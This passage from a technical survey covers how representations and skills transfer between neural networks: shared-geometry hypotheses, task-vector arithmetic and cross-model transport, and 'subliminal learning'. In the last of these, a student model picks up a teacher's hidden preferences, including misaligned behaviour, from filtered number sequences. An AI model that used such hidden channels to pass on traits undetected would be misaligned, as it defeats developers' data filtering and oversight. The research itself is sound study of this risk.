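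This matters for the lens because its vectors measure how sensitive the output is to changes in the activations. They therefore transform like probes under a change of basis, but the researchers add them to activations like steering directions. Probes and steering directions transform the same way, up to scale, only when the change of basis is a rotation, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

Normalization doesn't make the angles between words equal across models. "Elephant" and "mammoth" could be 20 degrees apart in one model and 70 degrees apart in another, and no rotation would match both words. Two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and overall scale exactly when all their dot products agree up to a constant factor. This condition is close to Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances, and real models meet it only approximately. Murphy and Brostow compared the similarities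 between pairs of words in different language models and found a correlation of 0.76. The correlations between language models and the other kinds of model were mostly lower.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Something else must therefore make the angles similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside; photographs and sentences are like different shadows of one world. The paper proposes three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

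It also gives a mathematical argument for an idealized world made up of separate events. A network learns to tell which events occur close together, and ends up with vectors whose dot products equal, apart from a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

This is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If elephants appear in 1% of scenes, acacia trees in 2% and both in 0.5%, their pointwise mutual information is log 25, or about 3.2. A network trained on photographs and one trained on descriptions would learn the same value if the photographs and descriptions were both complete records of the scenes. All the dot products would then match apart from the constant. Subtracting each network's average vector would remove the constant, and the two sets of vectors would then differ only by a rotation.

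Real records are incomplete, since a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and the paper gives "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something an image may not be able to convey. The researchers tested 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models had more overlap, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

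Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, present a theorem about a different kind of training, in which a network learns to give similar vectors to two observations of the same scene. Under idealized conditions, networks trained this way separately on images and text learn the same vectors, except for a rotation. As a practical test, they trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on different texts about the same web images. It scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

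The experiment is a more convincing explanation than the theorem. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that the theorem assumes training has only one solution apart from rotations. If both observations always come from the same state of the world, many unrelated solutions are usually equally good. The theorem also assumes that every observation fully determines the scene, but captions don't.

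### Neighbours without distances

The best-known criticism of the hypothesis is about how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some popular scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Activations with more dimensions match better by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced.

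This removed most of the trend in measures of overall geometry. For one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models come to agree on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

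A rotation preserves every distance, so Murphy and Brostow's result seems to require the stronger kind of agreement. Chance similarity can't explain the result, because rotations fitted on mismatched words had almost no effect. But their closest matches are between language models, while Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models. Murphy and Brostow made a similar comparison with the text-free classifiers, and there the rotation had less than a quarter of the native effect. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

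Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with a much larger collection of images. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may just be another car, but in a large one a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The agreement didn't fall when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items.

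Captions explain part of the gap. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that the wording of any single caption adds noise, which lowers measured agreement. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) used careful, detailed captions and got scores of just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. They also found that better language models again agreed more with vision models, a trend that Koepke and colleagues had found to level off in recent models. But when Koepke and colleagues tried longer captions, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, with the two kinds of model still well short of full agreement.

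Coarse agreement would also explain why moving a word into a classifier trained without text raises the scores of its sibling categories so much. If both models place elephants near other large mammals but arrange those mammals differently, a rotation can map "elephant" to the right region without reliably picking out the elephant.

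## Copying a learned skill as a difference in weights

The transfers described so far moved vectors between activations and did not change the receiving model's weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, does change the weights, so another way to copy a skill is to copy that change.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the change a task vector. They compute it by subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, entry by entry:

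τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Adding λτ to a copy of the base model applies the task vector τ at strength λ. With λ = 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. The method becomes useful when someone subtracts a task vector or adds several.

The image experiments used CLIP and eight tasks, including recognizing cars, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the task at 60.9%, so the large drop was specific to the task. In a separate experiment, subtracting the vector produced by fine-tuning GPT-2 on toxic comments from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

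Adding the vectors for two tasks produced a single model with 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, the best model reached 91.2%. The vectors account for only part of these percentages, because the untouched models' average accuracy was already 54% to 69% of the fine-tuned models'.

The loss comes from interference. If a layer multiplies its input h by its weights, adding two task vectors changes the output by

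(τ₁ + τ₂)h = τ₁h + τ₂h.

On an input from the first task, τ₂h is unwanted. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles and suspect that this limits the interference. But vectors at right angles can still interfere. A matrix with a single 1 in its top left corner is at right angles to one with a single 1 in its bottom left corner, yet the outputs of both depend on the first number in h.

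Task arithmetic depends more on whether each vector changes the model only on its own task's inputs. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) call this property weight disentanglement and identify it as the crucial factor. They strengthened it by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network.

### What a common ancestor provides

All of these models started from the same base. To see why that matters, suppose model A has one neuron for stripes and another for wheels, and its "zebra" score is the sum of their activations weighted by (1, 0). Fine-tuning on zebras changes the weights to (3, 0), so the task vector is (2, 0). Model B computes the same scores but has the neurons in the opposite order, so its weights are (0, 1). Adding (2, 0) to B's weights gives (2, 1), so wheels now raise its zebra score.

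Two copies of one base model have their neurons in the same order, and ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave most of them with the same function. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations entering each layer stay close to their original values throughout fine-tuning. Smaller training steps probably help, since Ilharco and colleagues got worse results from adding task vectors after fine-tuning with larger steps.

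A raw copy gives little or no benefit when the two models have no common ancestor, even if their designs are identical. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, added task vectors from one CLIP model to another that had learned from different images. Average accuracy on five tasks rose only from 54.4% to 54.8%, even though they had tuned the strength of the added vectors on validation data. Fine-tuning the receiving model raised accuracy to 94.7%. In a similar test on eight tasks, Son and colleagues added raw vectors at full strength, and accuracy fell by 8 points.

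The base model a vector comes from can matter more than the task it was trained for. Eight vectors for different tasks combine fairly well if they come from one base model. But when Rinaldi and colleagues added vectors for the same task from five different base models to a sixth, the sixth model's average accuracy fell to 39.6%.

The zebra example suggests reordering B's neurons to match A's. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers, first pairing whole attention heads and then the units inside each pair. Its method, TransFusion, needs no data. In later comparisons, TransFusion added only 1 to 2 points to the receiver's accuracy, so separately trained models must differ by more than the order of their parts.

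### Rotating a skill into a wider model

Reordering is also impossible when one model has more numbers in its activations than the other, because the weight matrices have different shapes. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, get around this with a method called THESEUS, which uses rotations. For each linear layer, it works as follows:

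1. Run both base models on the same few images and record the activations that enter and leave the layer.
2. Fit a rotation R_in that takes the sender's input activations as close as possible to the receiver's, and a second rotation R_out for the output activations.
3. Compute the receiver's update from the sender's: τ_B = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ.
4. Add ατ_B to the receiver's weights, with the strength α chosen on labelled validation images.

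From right to left in the formula, R_inᵀ translates the receiver's input into the sender's coordinates, τ_A computes the change fine-tuning would have made there, and R_out translates that change back.

Suppose the sender's layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its update adds twice the first input to the second output, so (x, y) gives (0, 2x). The receiver's layer has three inputs and three outputs. R_in takes (x, y) to (0, x, y), and R_out takes (a, b) to (b, a, 0). For a receiver input (p, q, r), translating back to the sender's inputs gives (q, r), the old update gives (0, 2q), and R_out gives (2q, 0, 0). The new update is a 3 × 3 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2, so it has the same magnitude as the old one. It ignores p, which has no counterpart in the sender.

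"Rotation" is a slightly loose term when the models have different widths. In this example, the map preserves lengths and angles but fills only two of the receiver's three dimensions. A map from a wide model to a narrow one has to drop some dimensions.

Rinaldi and colleagues transferred vectors for the same eight image tasks from a CLIP model to a wider one trained on different data. The last column shows each gain divided by the 31.6 points that the wider model gains from its own fine-tuning.

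| Receiver | Average accuracy | Change in points | Share of fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58.8% | | |
| Raw copy, padded with zeros | 58.5% | −0.3 | none |
| Random update | 59.0% | +0.2 | 1% |
| Random update carried by THESEUS, 32 images | 59.1% | +0.4 | 1% |
| THESEUS, 32 images | 64.6% | +5.8 | 18% |
| THESEUS, 160 images | 66.6% | +7.9 | 25% |
| THESEUS, 1,600 images | 69.5% | +10.7 | 34% |
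| Fine-tuned itself | 90.4% | +31.6 | 100% |

The two random controls rule out the idea that any change of this size would help. But even with 1,600 images, about two-thirds of the skill doesn't transfer, and the share that does varies by task. With that many images, the receiving model got nearly half of the fine-tuning gain on handwritten digits and house numbers, but only about a fifth on traffic signs. Transferring vectors from a wider model to a narrower one gave similar shares.

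Restricting the maps to rotations is essential here, although the same restriction slightly reduced performance when Murphy and Brostow carried words between language models. When Rinaldi and colleagues replaced both rotations with unrestricted linear maps, the receiver's accuracy dropped below 5%. With so few images, an unrestricted fit can stretch rarely used directions enormously. The ridge penalty prevented this in the earlier experiments with linear maps.

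A partial copy can still shorten fine-tuning. When ordinary fine-tuning started from the transferred vectors, the receiving model got as far in 50 steps as it otherwise would in 150.

### The same method on language models

Rinaldi and colleagues also transferred skills from T5-3B, a Google language model, to the smaller T5-Large. The tasks mostly involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. After adding the transferred vector to T5-Large's weights, they froze those weights and trained a new linear classifier on the model's activations.

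| Batches used for the rotations and the classifier | Untouched receiver | With carried vector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.9% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 76.8% | 84.1% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 85.8% |

Full fine-tuning of the receiver reached 87.9%. The vector makes the relevant information much easier for the classifier to extract when labels are scarce, but most of that benefit disappears as the classifier gets more examples.

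A harder test used the classifier from the sender's fine-tuning instead of a new one. With 100 batches, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 42.4% for the untouched receiver and 91.1% for a fine-tuned one. That is 34% of the gain from fine-tuning, but the untouched receiver had a random classifier, so some of the improvement may come from the sender's classifier rather than the transferred vector. On summarizing news articles, the best result was 22% of the gain from fine-tuning, measured by overlap with the reference summaries.

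### Gradients instead of activations

Three other methods use different information to fit an update to the receiver.

GradFix, from the 2025 paper on gradient-sign masking, works only between models of the same design. It computes the receiving model's gradient on a few labelled examples and takes a majority vote across them on whether each weight should go up or down. It then keeps the entries of the task vector that match the vote and sets the rest to zero. With one example per category, average accuracy on the five image tasks rose from 54.5% to 64.5%, which is a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. With 50 examples per category, accuracy on T5 models rose from 43.5% to 58.5%, a third of the gain from fine-tuning.

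It is less clear how much of this skill comes from the sender. In one variant, the researchers flipped the signs of entries that disagreed with the vote instead of deleting them, so the receiver's examples determined every sign and the sender supplied only the size of each change. This variant scored 64.2%, almost the same as the standard version. Fine-tuning on the same few examples averaged 59.9%, so the sizes may help, but the labelled examples could supply most of the skill.

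Son and colleagues' method, BiCo, uses gradients differently. They start from how fine-tuning builds a task vector. For one linear layer and the simplest kind of training,

τ = −Σ η g xᵀ,

where x is the activation entering the layer at a training step, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. Each term reads along x and writes along g. BiCo therefore fits the input rotation to activations, as THESEUS does, but fits the output rotation to gradients, which show which output directions matter for the task. This requires labelled examples, whereas THESEUS needs labels only to choose the strength.

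In a transfer to a wider CLIP model, BiCo used 100 images and gained 18.9 of a possible 35.2 points (54%). On T5, with 50 examples, it raised accuracy from 54.7% to 67.0%, while THESEUS reached 60.6%.

The newest method, ARIADNE, doesn't carry weights at all. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, run the sender before and after fine-tuning and record how much each block's output changes, from s to s′. They rotate this difference into the receiver's coordinates and look for a change ΔW to one matrix in the matching block that would produce it. Leaving out a constant term, they minimize

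Σ‖ΔW h − R(s′ − s)‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²,

where h is the activation entering that matrix. The two models can have different numbers of blocks, because the method pairs blocks by relative depth. Shifting every pair by one block cost at most about 2 points. Copying the fine-tuned activations s′ themselves, instead of the change, worked much worse.

Each of these methods looks best in its own paper. The table compares the points gained on one transfer that several papers tested, from a 12-block CLIP model to a 24-block one.

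| Method | In the THESEUS paper | In the BiCo paper | In the ARIADNE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| THESEUS | +6.6 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| BiCo | | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| ARIADNE | | | +10.7 |

The middle column uses 73.0%, the average of the untouched receiver's eight scores. The BiCo paper prints 70.3%, which makes its gains look larger. The papers also differ in the number of images and in how they match blocks, and Son and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the update. It's hard to say whether ARIADNE or BiCo is better. ARIADNE's gain of 10.7 points is about half the gain from fine-tuning the larger model.

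ARIADNE's results on language models depend heavily on which skill is transferred. Rinaldi and colleagues transferred instruction-following from a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model's score on a test of instructions that a program can check rose from 25.4% to 43.5%, nearly matching the 43.8% of its own instruction-tuned version. Mathematical skill hardly transferred. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 points from a smaller model's mathematical training, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.9.

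The 3-billion-parameter model had little room to improve, because its score of 73.9% was already close to the sender's 76.3%. The smallest model started at only 33.2%, but Rinaldi and colleagues suggest that it lacked the capacity for the skill. Following instructions may mostly require a model to use abilities it already has, while solving harder problems requires computations that a small change to each block can't provide.

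All these image models belong to the CLIP family, and each transfer between language models is also between members of a single family. There is no evidence yet that the methods work between models with unrelated designs.

### One concept or a bundle

A task vector covers far more than a single concept such as "elephant". The traffic-sign task has 43 categories and the car task has 196. In the THESEUS experiments, fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 images each, so every vector combines the effects of about 256,000 images, counting repeats. By Son and colleagues' formula, each image adds rank-one pieces to the vector, but nothing in the training gives individual pieces separate meanings.

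A skill can be copied without transferring every weight change. ARIADNE changes one matrix per block, which in these image models is about a third of the block's weights. GradFix reports an idealized test in which the researchers fine-tuned the receiver and kept only the entries of the sender's vector whose signs matched the resulting weight changes. Those entries alone gave the receiver 78% of the gain from fine-tuning. Many of the weight changes are therefore dispensable, but this doesn't show that the skill is a single direction or concept.

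Other abilities change along with the skill. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest CLIP model on a single task, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 48.2%, averaged over the eight tasks. Adding the full task vector to the base model reproduces this loss along with the skill. In the largest model, ImageNet accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Some side effects are useful. For example, the vector for handwritten digits also improves recognition of house numbers. The vectors for these two tasks and for traffic signs, which often contain numbers, are among the most similar to one another.

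Skills can still interfere with each other after a transfer. ARIADNE raised the larger CLIP model's accuracy by 10.7 points on average when the model received one task at a time. When Rinaldi and colleagues transferred all eight vectors separately and then combined them in one model, the average gain was 4.5 to 5.1 points, and accuracy on some tasks fell below that of the unmodified model.

Arithmetic can sometimes separate parts of the bundle. Ilharco and colleagues took 125 kinds of object that appear both in photographs and in sketches and split them into two halves, which they illustrate with dogs and lions. To improve a model on sketches of lions without training it on any, they computed

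τ(sketched lions) ≈ τ(sketched dogs) + τ(photographed lions) − τ(photographed dogs).

This raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting and labelling 100 sketches. It suggests that the objects and the style of the pictures make partly separate contributions to a task vector. Ilharco and colleagues also improved recognition of the category "king" by combining vectors for "queen", "man" and "woman", without training on any pictures of kings. But CLIP had probably already learned about kings from captions, so the arithmetic may have made an existing concept easier to use rather than creating a new one.

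## Passing on a preference through unrelated numbers

Copying a task vector requires access to the weights of both models, but distillation requires only the outputs of one. In distillation, a student model trains to imitate text that a teacher model produces. Developers commonly use this to make smaller or cheaper models. Nobody has to locate a concept in either model or fit a map between them, so the student may also acquire things nobody meant to copy.

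In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a preference never mentioned in the text it is trained on. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

### Numbers from an owl lover

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Give a language model an instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
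2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers, such as 796, 689, 494.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions.

A control student trains on numbers that the same model generated without the owl instruction. If the student names owls much more often than the control does, the preference must have come through the numbers. The original paper also tried computer code and step-by-step reasoning in place of numbers, and transferred misaligned behaviour as well as a liking for animals.

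Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code. They had each teacher write 30,000 answers, then filtered these and cut them to 10,000. They confirmed the general result for animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found larger effects for politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher had a preference for Trump named him in about 78%.

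The effect varied widely across animals and models. When the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student became less likely than the control to name that animal. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any preference. Chess moves could replace the numbers, but they usually transferred the preference less strongly.

### Why imitation pulls the student toward the teacher

Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the teacher's initial weights. The argument is easiest to follow if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

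Call the shared initial weights θ₀, and suppose a little training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output number responds to each weight. The student is still at θ₀. If it takes one gradient step of size η to imitate the teacher's output on that input, its weights change by

ηJᵀJΔ.

The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

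Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the input was about, unless Δ has no effect on the output. In that case it doesn't move at all. If Δ was itself a small gradient step toward liking owls, the student's step also makes it like owls slightly more.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have only two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Each model's number output is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights to (1, 0), which changes its number output from 0 to 1. The student is then trained to output 1. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent moves the student's weights to (0.5, 0.5). The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although it was trained only on numbers.

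Another model might have the same number output but compute its liking for owls as a − b. The same training would also move its weights to (0.5, 0.5), but its liking for owls would stay at 0. A common starting point matters because the same change in weights then has the same effect in both models. It matters for task vectors for much the same reason.

The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps aren't guaranteed to keep moving the student toward the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether they do, using a small image classifier from the original paper. The classifier has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits through training that scored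 only the digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher, received only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

The student then recognized 55% of real handwritten digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of the training steps, the imitation gradient had a component that also improved digit recognition. This component was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the imitation and digit-recognition gradients. But when Kitkana and Arora removed it from every step where it helped, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

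A language model that acquires a liking for owls only uses an existing concept in a new way. The digit classifier could not recognize digits before it imitated the teacher, so in this case distillation added a new ability.

### Whether it depends on low-rank fine-tuning

Most of the language-model experiments don't train all of the student's weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to produce the new weights

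W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The product BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, where r is the rank. α sets the size of the change. If W₀ is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this restriction causes the effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 examples at a range of ranks. As the rank increased, the effect grew and then shrank, peaking at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for owls, eagles and wolves. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models.

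Nief and colleagues found that the preference also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. The table shows how often students of a teacher with a preference for wolves named wolves, at whichever rank gave the highest rate. The untrained model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

| Instruction during training | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" | Tested with no instruction |
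|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

Most of these students' preference for wolves appeared only when the conversation opened as it had during training. In students trained with the Qwen instruction on cat or eagle numbers, applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the preference for that animal.

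The claim about full fine-tuning turned out to be too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained every weight of Pythia-160M on 10,000 number sequences. They saw no transfer at any of eight learning rates with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent, the preference did transfer, though more weakly than with LoRA. Blank and colleagues had concluded that transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, but Tang and colleagues also achieved it with LoRA and plain gradient descent by using a learning rate several hundred times larger.

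In the Pythia test, students that acquired a strong preference also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token. A rise of 1 nat means that the model typically assigns the correct next token 37% of the probability it did before.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, provides cleaner evidence because he discarded any student that no longer wrote coherent stories. He used the same Qwen model as Nief and colleagues and tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Low-rank students then picked up the preference well from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning still needed more data, up to 1 million examples for full fine-tuning. Repeating the 10,000 examples 40 times helped less than showing the student 25,800 different examples twice.

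In this set-up, the rank affects how much data the student needs rather than whether it can acquire the preference. It isn't clear why. Feng suggests that a larger dataset contains more of the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would produce different numbers. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) instead attributes the need for data to random noise, since the student is trained on only one number sampled from the teacher's probabilities at each position.

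Under either explanation, the preference still depends on the opening instruction. This dependence limits where the preference shows up, not how the student acquires it.

### Between models with different starting weights

The original experiments had failed to transfer a preference between independently trained models, which suggested that the teacher and student must share their initial weights. The theorem guarantees that training moves the student toward the teacher when they share those weights, but it doesn't show what happens when they don't.

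Tang and colleagues studied the question with small Pythia models that differ in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They also used models from OLMo, another open family. They trained thousands of students under many settings, along with control students that learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

A run counted as a success only if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than the highest-scoring control student did. The medians below cover only successful runs. Each rise is the student's probability for the animal minus that of its own matched control.

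| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

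The preference does transfer between different models, but the effect is usually weaker than it looks in the table. When the models differed in initial weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, fewer than about 590 would have done so in 95% of cases. The 35-point median covers nearly all the same-model runs, whereas the 0.8-point median covers only the best fifth of the runs between those different models. The typical run between them transferred even less, though there were exceptions, including one rise of 61 points.

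The gap was smaller in OLMo, where the median success was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different initial weights and training data.

Tang and colleagues had to train two new models to test the effect of initial weights. They found that three published Pythia models, which were supposed to differ from the original in their initial weights, had exactly the same weights as the original at the first training step, apparently because of a reset.

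A student can learn more if it receives the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the tokens the teacher chose. Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. A preference for bears then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

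Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that this version is less mysterious because the full probabilities can reveal the teacher's bias directly. A teacher that likes bears may raise the probability of "bear" even where the text is about something else. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from the training signal, transfer within one model dropped sharply, and transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost vanished.

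### What the numbers contain

A teacher with a preference for dogs might simply use certain numbers more often. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers. They then took answers from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new sequences reflected the teacher's number frequencies but had none of its ordering and no connection to the numbers in the prompt.

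Across four animals and three Pythia models, these artificial sequences produced 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer. In four OLMo models, with a preference for elephants, they produced 5% to 36%. Number frequencies can therefore account for much of the transfer in the Pythia models but little of it in the OLMo models.

The Pythia figures need correcting for answer length. The teachers' own answers mostly contained a single number, because fine-tuning had taught them to stop early, while the artificial answers contained about ten. A student trained on the artificial answers therefore saw far more numbers drawn from the teacher's favourites. For dogs in Pythia-160M, artificial answers kept 62% of the transfer when they contained about ten numbers, but 29% when they contained only one.

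The particular numbers matter too. Tang and colleagues kept the uneven frequencies but assigned them to different numbers with the same number of digits. Transfer then fell nearly to the control level in five of six comparisons.

In larger models trained to follow instructions, the frequency of each number seems to matter less. Cloud, Le and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which changed their order but not their frequencies, and transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Schrodi and colleagues got the same result with Qwen and Gemma. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

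None of this explains why a liking for pandas would change the numbers a model produces. The model may have learned an association from text. For example, a teacher that loves cats might produce more nines because people say cats have nine lives. The connection could instead be an accident of the weights, left over from random initialization or from superposition, the overlap between concepts.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue for the accidental explanation. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in animal preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If learned associations transmitted the preference, the noise should have disrupted them and made the change smaller.

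This would explain why the teacher and student usually have to be the same model. The numbers have no general connection to cats, but two identical models share the same accidental link between them. Hadley and Gultepe accept that the experiment doesn't prove noise is the only cause. The noise may also have made the student easier to change by any kind of training. Tang and colleagues found small effects between models with different initial weights, which suggests that some connections are shared, since there should be no such transfer if every connection were an accident of one model's weights.

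### Copying a direction without finding it

Blank and colleagues propose that the student copies a shift in the teacher's activations. They found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, much as a steering vector would. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers then shifts the student's activations in a similar direction.

When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. Students even learned to imitate random vectors that the researchers had added to a teacher's activations, although these vectors had no meaning and produced no recognizable preference.

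If this is right, distillation can copy a direction from one model to another without anyone locating it. The method also needs no map between the two models' coordinates, because they already use the same ones, but it doesn't provide such a map for different models. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen and OLMo, each with its own vectors for the same preferences, and measured how well each model then predicted the other's numbers. The vectors improved these predictions much less reliably than they improved predictions of a model's own numbers, and OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

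Hadley and Gultepe found the same kind of copying when a steering vector gave the teacher its preference, but not when a written instruction did. Part of the disagreement may come from what each group compared. Blank and colleagues measured the shift caused by the instruction itself. Hadley and Gultepe used a vector taken from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", which may not match the effect of telling a model to love cats. But their attempt to train a steering vector directly on the numbers from instructed teachers also failed.

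Tang and colleagues raise a further doubt. In Pythia, how well a teacher's vector could steer the model was closely related to how much preference it transferred, but this relationship disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

### Whether one preference travels alone

Most of these experiments ask only whether the student acquired the teacher's preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also measured what happened to other preferences. They used 30 colours, for example, and trained a separate student on numbers from a teacher that liked each one. For every teacher colour z and every possible answer z′, they calculated

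SL(z, z′) = average of log [P(z′ after training) / P(z′ before training)],

taken over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" They did the same for cities and animals, with several models and several kinds of training data. The teacher and student always started as the same model.

The teacher's own preference gained more than any other answer in 222 of 900 cases. It would have come first in only about 30 if the gains had nothing to do with the teacher. The data therefore favours the right answer, but usually not by enough to single it out.

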